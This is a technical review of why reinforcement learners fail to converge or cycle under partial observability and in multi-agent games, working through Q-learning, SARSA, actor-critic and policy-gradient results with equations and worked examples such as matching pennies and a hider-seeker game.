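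A stability analysis shows that the oscillation is a true limit cycle of the new equations. At an intensity of choice of 1, the fixed point is stable up to γ ≈ 0.75, where a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation makes it unstable and creates a stable loop around it. At γ = 0.8, any two agents that start with even slightly different policies end up on the loop. Two identical agents still reach the fixed point, but this can take extremely long. For one starting point, the paper gives four billion steps in the text but 40 million in a figure caption.

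Goll and colleagues compared their equations with simulated learners, using five runs per starting point. The equations reproduced the metastable phases, the oscillation at γ = 0.8 and the convergence at γ = 0. They also reproduced the effect of very high initial ratings, which made agents skip the long phase of apparent cooperation. The equations could not predict when a particular run would leave a metastable phase, because that depends on chance.

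In the two-state task, the infinite-batch assumption makes learning look worse than it is because it discards the +1s, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it obscures a limit cycle that real incremental learners enter. That cycle is not catastrophic, because each agent keeps returning to defection, which always earns at least 1, while the worst payoff is 0. Goll and colleagues expect similar behaviour in environments with two states and rare transitions between them, but they leave partial observability to future work.

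### Batches of any size

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, cover the range between one step and infinity, and they allow for hidden states. If a particular observation and action occur together on a share p of all steps, a batch of B steps contains the pair at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^B.

In the equations for a finite batch size B, the probability that an action appears in a batch sets how fast that action's rating changes. For B = 1, this probability equals p, the chance that the agent takes the action on a given step, which is the factor that Goll and colleagues introduced. As B grows, it approaches 1, its value in the batch equations. An action that the agent takes on 2% of steps would appear in 73% of batches of 64.

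The equations describe two other kinds of learner. An ε-greedy agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes its highest-rated action. An actor–critic agent stores its policy separately from its value estimates and uses the estimates to adjust the policy. For both kinds, Geng and colleagues prove that a joint policy that is deterministic apart from any ε exploration is stable if every action it prescribes is strictly better than the alternatives, given how everyone behaves. Batch size affects how fast the ε-greedy learners approach such a policy, but not whether it is stable.

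A blind agent in the two-state task has no such policy, because always choosing Left makes Right the better action, and vice versa. When the equations are applied to an ε-greedy agent with a single observation, the rating of the higher-rated action falls relative to the other. This drives the two ratings to a tie, with each action rated higher half the time. The average reward under either policy is −(1 − ε)², or −0.81 for ε = 0.1.

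This value again leaves out the +1s, because Geng and colleagues assume that the environment settles into its long-run pattern before the ratings change. That assumption is hard to justify at a tie, where a tiny change in the ratings is enough to reverse the agent's preference. The agent may therefore switch every few steps and collect many +1s. Their extension makes the model of updating more realistic but doesn't resolve the doubt about the catastrophic cycle.

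They find a similar link in a game where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Defecting is always better for the individual, yet two identical agents that update after every step can end up cooperating more often than not. This requires high initial ratings and an ε below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 0.29 for b = 2 and c = 1. Unequal update frequencies keep the ratings biased, as with the transient cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here the equations predict that the cooperation lasts.

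Geng and colleagues also calculate that the noise in the updates is proportional to 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch size B halves it. In simulations of a game with two stable outcomes, one better for both agents, learners with smaller batches escaped the worse outcome sooner. Noise can therefore free learners from a state that would be permanent under the deterministic equations. It might also free them from a catastrophic cycle if the cycle pulls them back weakly enough, but at β′ = 400 with batches of 1,024 the pull appears to be much stronger than the noise.

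A cycle may do little harm. In one of their simulations, actor–critic learners chose among whole strategies for a repeated game, such as "cooperate if the other agent cooperated last time". The population ended up cycling perpetually between three groups of strategies, but cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout and the average payoff stayed near that of mutual cooperation.

A related paper with several of the same authors, *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), studies actor–critic learners that see the state. Without exploration, their policies in a two-state competitive game went from periodic orbits to chaos as the agents gave more weight to future rewards. The paper's equations also assume that the value estimates settle before the policies move, so they cannot test rapid switching.

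### Learners with neural networks

Most current systems use a neural network instead of a table of ratings, and no exact equations are available for them. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2026) therefore measures cycling directly from training runs. It records each agent's parameters after every update and applies standard tests to the recorded path, including its noise. It mainly studies independent deep Q-networks, in which each agent trains its own network to estimate the ratings.

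The clearest cycling occurred in matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Neither can do better than choosing at random. Tabular learners with small learning rates followed the loops that theory predicts, but deep Q-networks with Boltzmann exploration spiralled outwards. With ε-greedy exploration, the networks' parameters traced an approximate loop.

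In matching pennies, the path had a correlation dimension of 1.15, where a point has a dimension of about 0 and a simple loop about 1. Its Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when nearby paths separate, was 0.039. Rudd-Jones and colleagues interpret this as cyclical behaviour, although by their own criteria a positive exponent and a non-integer dimension above 1 are signs of chaos. Random noise can also push nearby paths apart, so these measurements do not clearly distinguish a noisy cycle from chaos. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the exponent was close to 0 and the dimension was 0.44, which they interpret as convergence to a fixed point.

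The learners may also show a quasi-cycle, an oscillation that continues only because noise keeps disturbing a system that would otherwise settle. Deterministic equations cannot produce quasi-cycles, so real learners may keep oscillating even when a deterministic model predicts convergence.

The settings also had different effects from those in the Prisoner's Dilemma model. Raising the discount factor towards 1 reduced cycling in matching pennies, whereas a higher discount factor caused it in Goll and colleagues' model. The games and the learners both differ, so the threshold of 0.75 is not a general rule. The networks reached a fixed point when exploration fell to zero by the end of training, but cycled when a small amount remained.

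Only one of the environments, Simple Spread, had hidden information. In it, three agents with a partial view must each cover a different landmark without colliding. Rudd-Jones and colleagues report an exponent near 0 and a dimension of 0.44, and they describe the result as a quasi-cycle. But the paper's earlier version, *Understanding Individual Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists the same values, to the last digit, for all three reported measurements in a different environment, a cooking game called Overcooked, and describes them as convergence to a fixed point. Until someone explains the match, this result is weak evidence about neural learners with a partial view.

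The measurements also cover the networks' parameters, not the rewards, so they cannot show whether any of the cycles was catastrophic. Deep Q-networks also usually train on stored experience from many earlier policies, while the idealised learner's infinite batch comes from a single policy. In the two-state task, the stored experience would include steps from both the Left and Right phases, so the agent would no longer judge each action only by how it performs in the state where the current policy keeps it.

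## Why can learning from observations have no stable policy?

Q-learning has a convergence proof, and the catastrophic cycle does not contradict it, because the proof assumes that the learner sees the true state. Gordon (1995) gives the core of the argument for a version of the algorithm that updates the whole table at once. Each round replaces every entry by

T(Q)(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b),

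where r̄(s, a) is the average reward for action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows. (Papers on this subject usually leave out the factor 1 − γ on rewards, so a constant reward of 1 has the value 1/(1 − γ).) If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, they differ by at most γd after one round. With γ = 0.9, a gap of 10 shrinks to 9, then to 8.1, and falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds. All starting tables therefore approach the same final table.

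This equation does not depend on how the agent behaves. Crook (2006) points out in *Learning in a State of Confusion* that even an agent that wanders at random is learning towards the same table. A poor policy may slow learning, but it cannot change that table as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

State aliasing removes this protection. The term means that several states produce the same observation, as when a robot faces a wall and many places look alike. The average reward for an action after observation o then mixes the rewards from all the states behind o:

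r̄(o, a) = Σ_s B(s | o) r̄(s, a).

The weights B are the implied belief, which changes with the policy. The probabilities of the next observation are mixtures of the same kind. If a fixed policy collected the data, the learning target would stay the same, but an agent that acts on its own ratings changes the target as it learns.

### Two policies that each favour the other

The simplest case is the blind agent in the two-state task, where whichever action the agent favours earns less than the other. A greedy or ε-greedy agent has only two possible policies in this task, and following either one produces evidence that the other is better. More data would not help, because even the exact average reward is higher for the action the agent does not favour.

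Perkins (2001), in *Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, proved a similar failure for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that bases its new estimate on the next action the agent takes instead of the best one. In his example, the agent takes two actions per episode, all states look the same, and the final reward depends on the pair of actions. Suppose the pair 0, 0 gives a reward of 0, the pair 1, 1 gives 1, and either mixed pair gives 2. An agent that nearly always chooses action 0 rates it close to 0. It takes action 1 almost only in mixed pairs, so it rates that action at 1 or more. If it nearly always chooses action 1, it rates that action close to 1 and action 0 at 1.5 or more. The agent therefore keeps switching between the better and the worse of its two deterministic policies.

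SARSA(λ) is a version of SARSA in which the parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how directly later rewards count towards earlier actions. Pendrith and others had conjectured that it would converge if λ was close enough to 1. In Perkins's example it does not converge for any value of λ, and he notes that the argument extends to exploration that gradually fades to zero. However, the example relies on a discontinuity in ε-greedy choice, where a tiny change in the ratings can reverse the agent's preference. Perkins left open whether a smooth rule such as softmax could fail in the same way.

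### What a continuous choice rule guarantees

In *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, Perkins and Pendrith (2002) proved that under partial observability, Q-learning and Sarsa each have at least one fixed point if the choice rule is continuous in the ratings, as softmax is. According to Crook, the result covers tasks that run in episodes and assumes ergodicity, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every state in long-run proportions that do not depend on where it started. Discontinuous rules have no such guarantee, and Perkins and Pendrith gave an example in which a learner using one such rule, ε-greedy, never settles.

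Young and Sutton (2020) explain in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* that the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself. Here, each point is a table of ratings. The choice rule turns a table into a policy, the policy determines the share of time the agent spends in each state, and those shares determine the averages that make up the next table. If every step is continuous, so is the whole map. Since rewards are bounded, the tables stay inside a bounded box, and at least one table must then reproduce itself.

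The blind agent has only one variable, so its map fits on an ordinary graph. Let p be its current chance of choosing Left, and let f(p) be the chance it would have after fully re-evaluating both actions:

f(p) = 1 / (1 + exp[−2β′(1 − 2p)]).

This curve falls continuously from above 0.5 at p = 0 to below 0.5 at p = 1, so it must cross the diagonal f(p) = p, and it does so at p = 0.5. For a purely greedy agent, f(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is above it. This graph jumps over the diagonal, so it has no fixed point unless the agent breaks ties at random.

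The theorem guarantees that the crossing exists, but not that learners approach it. The slope of f there is −β′, so an agent that immediately adopted f(p) as its new policy would multiply any small deviation from 0.5 by −β′, and the deviation would grow whenever β′ exceeded 1. An agent with learning rate α moves only a fraction α of the way to f(p), which raises the stability limit to β′ = 2/α − 1. At β′ = 400 and α = 0.01, the even mix is still a fixed point, but practically every learner ends up in the cycle.

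Perkins and Precup (2002), in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, state that the 2002 theorem did not establish convergence. Crook writes in his literature review that the theorem does not guarantee convergence, but in a later chapter he writes that convergence to a single policy will occur under any continuous rule. The blind agent at β′ = 400 is a counterexample to the later claim for a fixed learning rate, at least in the idealised equations.

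### A fixed point that is worse than a coin toss

Even if a softmax learner settles, its policy may be poor. In Perkins and Pendrith's example, the agent travels around a small loop and has a choice only at A. Action 0 leads through B to a state from which the return to A gives a reward of +1. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.1 and leads directly to a state from which the return to A gives a reward of −1. The agent observes both of these states as C. The longer route averages a reward of 0.33 per step, while the shortcut averages −0.45.

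A one-step learner has a single rating for C, and both routes inherit it:

Q(A, 0) = γ² Q(C)

Q(A, 1) = 0.1 + γ Q(C).

With γ = 0.9, the longer route gets the higher rating only if Q(C) is below −1.11. C then looks so bad that it is worth arriving there later. But the longer route is also what makes C look good. Crook calculates the ratings for an agent that takes one route 99% of the time:

| Usual route | Rating of C | Rating of longer route | Rating of shortcut |
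|---|---|---|---|
| Longer route | 5.63 | 4.56 | 5.17 |
| Shortcut | −3.62 | −2.93 | −3.15 |

In each case the agent prefers the route it is not taking. Crook reports that in Perkins and Pendrith's runs, the ε-greedy learner kept switching but spent most of its time on the better route, while the softmax learner settled on the worse one.

According to the equations, softmax does badly here because its fixed point gets worse as it favours the higher-rated action more strongly. The two ratings are equal when the agent takes the longer route 35% of the time. The fixed point is at 39% when β = 10 and approaches 35% as β rises. Choosing each action half the time at A would earn 0.02 per step, compared with −0.06 at the fixed point for β = 10 and about −0.10 when β is very high.

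Crook also found that a learner in this task can settle on the better route if it stops exploring completely. The rating of the route not taken then stops changing. The two ratings start at 4.56 and 5.17 and fall alternately until the longer route's rating reaches its true value of 2.99, with the shortcut's rating fixed just below it. The policy is stable because the agent no longer collects the data that would change it. Crook had no general proof that stopping exploration works, or that the resulting policy is good.

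### Whether a learner would stay at the best policy

In *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, Pendrith and McGarity (1997) asked whether a learner that had reached the best observation-based policy would stay there. They call a policy a learning equilibrium if it remains unchanged when the learner's estimates are replaced by their expected values under that policy. The same policy can be an equilibrium for one learning algorithm but not for another.

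They proved that the best policies are always equilibria for one method, first-visit Monte Carlo without discounting. It rates an action by the total reward from the first time an observation appears in an episode until the end. Suppose the agent changes its action after a single observation o. Episodes that never reach o are unaffected, so the total reward of the policy changes by

J(new) − J(old) = P(o) [V_new(o) − V_old(o)],

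where P(o) is the probability of reaching o and V(o) is the average reward from the first visit onward. If another action had a higher rating, switching to it would raise the total, which is impossible for a policy that is already the best.

Discounting gives visits late in an episode less weight in the total, but not in the ratings. An action that mainly helps on late visits can then have the highest rating and still lower the total. One-step methods also lose the guarantee, because they pass on ratings that mix several states, as in the loop through C. A learner that uses discounting or a one-step method could reach the best policy and then leave it. Also, not every equilibrium is a best policy. Pendrith and McGarity give a two-choice example in which one equilibrium earns 1 and another earns 2.

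Perkins fixed the discounted case with a different rating. He still added up only the rewards that follow the observation's first appearance, but discounted each by the time since the start of the episode, as in the policy's total. He also assumed that the agent takes the alternative action every time the observation appears, instead of just once. His algorithm can settle only on a policy that no change at a single observation would improve. In a small maze, all 100 memoryless learners had settled permanently by episode 4,551, but some learners with a two-state memory were still switching after 10 million episodes.

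Testing actions consistently would also remove the blind agent's reason to switch. The agent would compare "always Left" with "always Right" and find both equally bad, at close to −1 per step. It could then keep either policy indefinitely, because the method considers only deterministic policies and so never evaluates an even mix of the two.

### Shared estimates without hidden states

An agent that sees the full state can have the same problem if there are too many states for a table. It then needs function approximation, a formula with fewer adjustable weights than there are states. In the simplest kind, state aggregation, all the states in a group share one estimate. Even though the agent can tell these states apart, the shared estimate depends on how often the policy visits each one. Perkins notes that his proof for SARSA(λ) also applies directly to this case.

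Gordon described such oscillations in 1996. Gordon (2000) later proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights end up in a bounded region for SARSA(0), the version with λ = 0, with a linear formula, although they may never converge to a point. Under any single policy, the average update moves the weights towards that policy's fixed point. Because there are finitely many greedy policies, one large sphere can enclose all their fixed points, and far enough outside it every policy's updates point inward on average. The proof requires learning rates that shrink on a suitable schedule and a policy that changes only between episodes.

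This rules out weights that grow without limit, which can happen in Q-learning with a linear formula. It implies little about reward, and Gordon concedes that the bound is too loose to suggest the estimates are useful. The blind agent's ratings also stay within bounds throughout its cycle, yet its reward is close to the minimum.

Young and Sutton examined the quality of the policies directly. Their agent starts at A and goes left, through B and D, or right, through C and E. The left route always earns a total of 0, and the right route 2. B and E share one estimate of future reward, and C and D share another. The agent evaluates its current policy, then goes to whichever of B and C has the higher estimate. Three versions of the task differ only in the order of the rewards.

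| Left route pays | Right route pays | Estimates of B and C while going left | Estimates of B and C while going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then +1 | −1, then +3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | switches forever |
| +1, then −1 | +3, then −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | keeps its first route |
| +1, then −1 | −1, then +3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | always ends up going left |

The first and last versions differ only in the order of two rewards on the left route, but the first produces an endless cycle and the last leads every learner to the worst policy. In the last version, an agent going right correctly estimates C's value as 2 but gives B a value of 3, which is actually E's value. It switches to the left, where its estimate for C becomes D's value of −1, and never goes back. It predicts the rewards on its own route perfectly, so its prediction errors would not reveal the mistake.

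Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor–critic methods 30 times on each version. In the first version, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor–critic learners, whose policies change continuously, settled on a mixture of the two routes. In the last version, all three methods consistently settled on the worse route. Q-learning initially moved towards the better route, so its average reward rose before collapsing.

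Neural networks were vulnerable when they were too small to represent every state separately. In the last version, 23 of the 30 networks with two hidden units ended with estimates that favoured the worse route, and the other seven kept switching. Networks with four hidden units learned to perform well in all three versions, though slowly in the last. A learning curve that has levelled off is therefore weak evidence of a good policy, especially if the learner cannot represent all the distinctions that matter.

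### What later work has changed

Under stricter conditions than the earlier existence result, Perkins and Precup proved that learning converges. Their learner fully evaluates its current policy with SARSA before changing it. It converges to the same limit from any starting policy if every action keeps some minimum probability and the policy responds weakly enough to changes in the ratings. How weak the response must be depends on the environment, which is usually unknown. The theorem also does not guarantee that the resulting policy is good.

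In the two-state task, a blind softmax agent that fully re-evaluates its policy each time converges only if β′ is below 1. Even with a perfect sensor, an agent with β′ that low would earn less than 0.76 per step, although 1 is possible.

*Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* (2023) says that the stability of Q-learning with linear function approximation had been an open research topic for more than three decades. It shows that the equations the algorithm tries to solve have a solution if the agent explores with a modified softmax rule. Kara and Yüksel prove that Q-learning with hidden states converges when it uses a finite history of observations and actions. They also bound how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best possible one, while Perkins and Precup's convergence theorem gives no such bound.

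## Do several learners cycle even when nothing is hidden?

Learners can cycle even when they all see the full state, because each agent's improvement changes what is best for the others. The incremental learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma cycled in a game with only one state. A cycle among agents with a partial view is therefore weak evidence that the missing information caused it. Attributing the cycle to partial observability requires knowing how the same learners behave when they see the full state.

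### Two players chasing each other

Matching pennies, the game in which Rudd-Jones and colleagues found the clearest cycling, shows how this happens. One player, the matcher, wins if the two coins match, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If the mismatcher favours heads, heads is best for the matcher. Once the matcher favours heads, the mismatcher does better with tails, which makes tails best for the matcher. When the matcher switches to tails, heads is again best for the mismatcher, and the cycle repeats. The only Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone, is for both to choose heads half the time.

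Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games*, found that a loop of best responses like this one produces limit cycles or chaos if the players adapt quickly enough. The softmax update from the two-state task shows how quickly that is. Let x be the matcher's log odds of choosing heads and y the mismatcher's. If the mismatcher chooses heads with probability q, heads earns the matcher 2q − 1 on average and tails earns 1 − 2q. The difference is 2(2q − 1), or 2 tanh(y/2). The next round is the same whatever the players do now, so its value cancels, leaving

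x_new = (1 − α)x + 2αβ′ tanh(y/2)

y_new = (1 − α)y − 2αβ′ tanh(x/2).

The blind agent's rule had the same two terms, but its push depended on its own log odds and pointed back towards the even mix. Here each player's push depends on the other player's log odds, so the pair moves sideways, around the even mix. Close to that point, the same approximation as before gives the multipliers

(1 − α) ± iαβ′,

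where i is the square root of −1. Complex multipliers rotate the pair (x, y) as well as stretching or shrinking it. The distance from the even mix changes by a factor of √[(1 − α)² + (αβ′)²] per update, which is greater than 1 if

β′ > √[(2 − α)/α].

At α = 0.01, the limit is about 14.1, exactly the square root of the blind agent's limit of 199. The blind agent moves towards its target, so its swings grow only if it overshoots by more than the original distance. The players step sideways, which by Pythagoras's theorem always takes them farther from the centre, and only the factor 1 − α pulls them back. At the limit, a sideways step of 14% of the distance to the centre increases that distance by about 1%, which the pull cancels.

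At β′ = 10, the policies circle the even mix about once every 62 updates, and each circuit brings them 27% closer. At β′ = 40, where the blind agent settles, they spiral outwards. If the matcher starts with a 55% chance of heads and the mismatcher with 50%, then after four updates the matcher is back at about 50%, but the mismatcher has moved to 43.5%, so the pair is farther from the even mix than when it started. A full circuit at this stage takes about 16 updates and nearly triples the distance.

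The spiral stops growing when the policies are almost deterministic, because tanh levels off while the pull towards the centre keeps increasing. The players settle into a stable loop of about 42 updates, in which each one's chance of heads swings between 0.1% and 99.9%. The matcher's expected reward under the current policies ranges from about −0.94 to 0.94, but it averages about 0 over a whole loop, the same as at the even mix. The game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the two can never be at their worst at the same time.

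Independent learners do not forecast their opponents' play, so they do not exploit a cycle by predicting it. A player that recognised the pattern could exploit it, which might end the cycling. Pangallo and colleagues reply that predicting an opponent takes effort, and that several players who forecast one another can also produce complicated dynamics.

### Do smaller steps stop the cycle?

In matching pennies, smaller steps raise the limit on β′, to 141 at α = 0.0001, and infinitely small steps remove it. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, proved that with infinitely small steps the policies settle in every two-player, two-action game, as long as both players explore. In continuous time, the area of any patch of starting points in the plane of log odds shrinks steadily. A limit cycle would enclose a patch whose area stayed the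 same, so none can exist. They believe that an earlier report of limit cycles in such games had mistaken slow convergence for cycling.

The shrinking comes from the same term that pulls the policies towards the centre, which acts as a gradual forgetting of past rewards. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* finds that in matching pennies, all interior paths lead to the even mix with forgetting, but paths near the even mix are closed orbits without it.

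A third player changes the result. James Jordan's 1993 game is a three-player version of matching pennies, in which player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. With the same update and rewards of 1 and −1, the multipliers that matter are

1 − α + αβ′(1 ± i√3)/2.

The push now acts outward as well as sideways. When β′ is above 2, the outward push exceeds the pull of forgetting, however small the steps are. The even mix is the only fixed point and the log odds stay bounded, so the policies must keep moving from all but exceptional starting points.

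| Learners | Hidden state? | Limit on β′ at α = 0.01 | Limit on β′ at α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, in the two-state task | yes | 199 | 19,999 |
| Two, in matching pennies | no | 14.1 | 141 |
| Three, in Jordan's game | no | 1.97 | 2.00 |

In Jordan's game, a cycle can also be better for the players than the equilibrium. If all three show heads, only player 3 loses, so it switches to tails. Player 2 then loses and switches, followed by player 1, and the three switch back to heads in the same order. Two players win and one loses at each of the six combinations in this loop, which avoids the two combinations where everyone loses. Players who spent equal time at each of the six would average 1/3 per round, compared with 0 at the even-mix equilibrium.

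This kind of cycling has been known since 1964, when Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game with three actions each in which fictitious play cycles instead of converging. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of their opponent's past actions. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain Shapley's and Jordan's examples with a graph. Each node is a combination of actions, and an arrow leads to another node whenever one player would gain by making that switch alone. If the arrows form a cycle with no way out, the cycle is stable under continuous versions of two standard learning rules. The cycle survives small changes to the payoffs because only their order matters. They also give an efficient test of stability for other cycles.

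Their equations contain no forgetting. Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) also use equations without forgetting in *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning*, which examines when learning can be chaotic. They study connected games with two actions per player in which each player's payoff depends on at most one other player, as in Jordan's game. Learning in these games can produce limit cycles but not chaos, however many players there are. Under further conditions on the payoffs, the players' combined reward over time is at least as high as at a Nash equilibrium.

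### Games in which the state changes

Matching pennies and its relatives have only one state. In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman constructed a game with two visible states, which determine whose turn it is. Only that player acts, either keeping the turn or sending it to the other player. Player 1 receives 1 when it keeps the turn and 3 when player 2 keeps it. Player 2 receives 1 when it keeps the turn and 3 when player 1 sends it. All other rewards are 0, and γ is 0.75. The table gives the total discounted reward, without the factor 1 − γ, from always keeping or always sending.

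| Player choosing | Other player always | Value of keeping | Value of sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | keeps | 4 | 9 |
| Player 2 | sends | 4 | 5.1 |
| Player 1 | sends | 4 | 0 |
| Player 2 | keeps | 4 | 0 |

No pair of deterministic policies is stable in this game, even though the players see the state and each other's moves. If player 2 keeps, player 1 should send. Player 2 should then send too, after which player 1 should keep and player 2 should go back to keeping. The only equilibrium with fixed policies has player 1 sending with probability 2/3 and player 2 sending with probability 5/12.

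A table of exact Q-values is not enough to find this equilibrium. In equilibrium, both actions are worth 4 to the player choosing, so the Q-values don't determine how often it should choose each one. Suppose player 1 receives 0.25 more when it sends and 0.25 more when player 2 keeps. Player 2 now has to send half the time in equilibrium, although both players' Q-values are the same as before. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same Q-values but a different equilibrium. They suggested that storing state values alongside the Q-values might help, but they knew of no algorithm that did so.

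They also studied value iteration, a planning method that knows the rules of the game and repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the previous estimates. With all values starting at zero, it ends up repeating five joint policies in this game:

1. player 1 sends and player 2 keeps;
2. both send;
3. player 1 keeps and player 2 sends;
4. both keep;
5. both keep again.

When played in reverse order, these policies form what Zinkevich and colleagues call a cyclic equilibrium. As long as everyone knows the current stage, no player can gain by deviating at any point. On its own turn, player 1 can expect a total of 5.2 to 6.8, depending on the stage, and player 2 can expect 4.3 to 4.7. Both can expect 4 in the equilibrium with fixed policies.

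Such games are not especially rare. In 26% of the largest random games with simultaneous moves and three actions per player, none of the tested update rules reached an equilibrium with fixed policies. One of the rules converged to a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. These results are for planners, though, and an agent that learns by trial and error does not normally know which stage of the cycle the others have reached.

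Barfuss and colleagues applied their deterministic learning equations to a two-state version of matching pennies with full observation. The players swap the roles of goalkeeper and penalty kicker when the state changes, which depends only on player 1's actions. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser 0. With β = 5 and γ = 0.1, Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.02 settled on the even mix in about 600 updates, but at a learning rate of 0.8 they entered a limit cycle.

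The formula for ordinary matching pennies predicts the value of γ at which this cycle stops, even though it does not include the second state. Because the rewards are 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, the limit on β′ doubles, to 2.45 at α = 0.8. With β = 5, the learners should therefore settle once γ exceeds 0.51. In the simulations, they settled once γ was slightly above 0.5.

Each player averaged about 0.5 per step on the cycle, the same as at the even mix. Barfuss and colleagues found a similar match between cycle and fixed point in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma. They suggest that cycles could be useful in some applications because fast learners reach them sooner.

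The actor–critic learners, whose equations have no forgetting term, mostly moved chaotically in the penalty game. In one run, with no state hidden, they instead stopped at a joint policy that gave player 1 a reward of 1 at every step and player 2 the worst possible reward, 0. Player 2 would have gained by changing its action, but the probability of the alternative had reached zero, and the update multiplies each probability by a factor, so it stayed at zero. In the exact equations the probability only approaches zero, so computer rounding probably made it reach zero.

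### Learning by gradients

Many current systems adjust a policy directly instead of rating actions. In policy-gradient learning, each agent takes small steps in the direction that improves its own result fastest. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) studied this method in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, using a standard problem from control engineering. Several controllers steer one system, which responds linearly to their inputs, and each tries to minimise its own quadratic cost. All the controllers see the full state.

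They proved that learning can stop only at a Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium may be a saddle point, which attracts learning paths from some directions and repels them in others. Controllers that start at random near a saddle point will almost certainly move away from it. The researchers generated 1,000 two-player games for each of many cost and input settings, and the share with a saddle-point equilibrium ranged from 0% to 25% across settings.

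In two of these games, they started the controllers near the equilibrium and let them learn with a step size of 0.05. Both pairs moved away and converged to a limit cycle, as did a group of three controllers in another game. In one game, smaller steps would not have kept the controllers near the equilibrium. The four eigenvalues that describe the gradient there are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. Each update multiplies a deviation in each eigenvalue's direction by 1 minus the step size times the eigenvalue, which gives 0.46, 0.90, 1.01 and 1.003. The last two factors exceed 1 for any positive step size, so deviations in those directions grow.

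A single controller that starts near the best policy converges to it, and two controllers with exactly opposed costs also converge from nearby starting points. The cycles therefore depend on having several learners with partly different aims. A controller's cost becomes infinite if the system is unstable, but costs stay finite on these cycles, so the system remains stable and the cycles are not catastrophic in the sense used here.

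### How to test whether hidden information is responsible

The direct test is to run the same game twice with the same learners, once with the state visible and once with it hidden, keeping the learning rate, intensity of choice, discount factor, batch size and starting policies the same. If the learners cycle in both runs, hidden information is not necessary for the cycle, though it may change the cycle's shape or how much harm it does. If they cycle only when the state is hidden, the missing information contributes to the cycle. Hiding the state can also have the opposite effect, as in Barfuss and Mann's noisy version of the penalty game, where it stabilized the learning.

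Comparing a single pair of runs can mislead if the settings are close to a stability limit. In matching pennies at α = 0.01, raising β′ from 14 to 15 turns convergence into cycling. Hiding the state could have a small effect that looks decisive near this limit but goes unnoticed at β′ = 40, so the comparison should cover a range of intensities and learning rates. It should also record rewards, since the cycles in matching pennies and in Jordan's game do not lower the players' average rewards.

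The blind agent's cycle at β′ = 400 passes this test because it disappears when the agent can see the state. With several agents, another run with the state hidden and all but one policy frozen would show whether the cycle depends on the other agents learning.

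## What does partial observability add when several agents learn?

When several agents learn, the rewards of an agent that sees the state change in that state only if the others act differently there. For an agent with a partial view, the implied belief about which state it is in changes too. In Barfuss and Mann's equations, that belief depends on the policy of every agent whose actions affect the state. When one agent changes its policy, the same observation can therefore correspond to a different mix of states for the others, and their rewards appear to change for no visible reason.

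### A hider and a seeker

A small game shows this effect on its own. It is a calculation from Barfuss and Mann's equations, not one of their experiments. A hider is in the left or the right room, and its action determines which room it will be in at the next step. A seeker reads a noisy sensor and searches one room. If the hider is there, the seeker gets 1 and the hider −1, and otherwise the reverse. The hider knows where it is. With a sensor that is wrong 20% of the time, the seeker's results after a "left" reading depend on the hider's habits:

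| Hider's chance of choosing left | Chance that the hider is on the left after a "left" reading | Average reward for searching left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | +0.95 |
| 50% | 80% | +0.60 |
| 10% | 31% | −0.38 |

The sensor is equally accurate in all three rows. If the hider chooses left less than 20% of the time, the seeker does better by searching the right room even when the sensor reads "left". A seeker that saw the hider would search the correct room and earn 1 in every row.

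When both agents learn and the seeker can see which room the hider is in, the seeker learns to search that room whatever the hider does. The hider then loses equally in both rooms, and its policy drifts to an even mix. Learning settles at any intensity of choice.

If the sensor is uninformative, the seeker has only the hider's habits to go on. Let x be the seeker's log odds of searching left, the same after both readings, and y the hider's log odds of choosing left. The equations become

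x_new = (1 − α)x + 2αβ′ tanh(y/2)

y_new = (1 − α)y − 2αγβ′ tanh(x/2).

This is matching pennies with an extra factor γ, because the hider's choice pays off one step later. The policies settle only if

β′ < √[(2 − α)/(αγ)],

which is about 14.9 at α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Above that limit the seeker and the hider chase each other without end. The cycle disappears if the seeker can see the room, and it also disappears if either player's policy is frozen. It therefore needs both the hidden state and the second learner. As in matching pennies, it cannot be catastrophic for both players at once.

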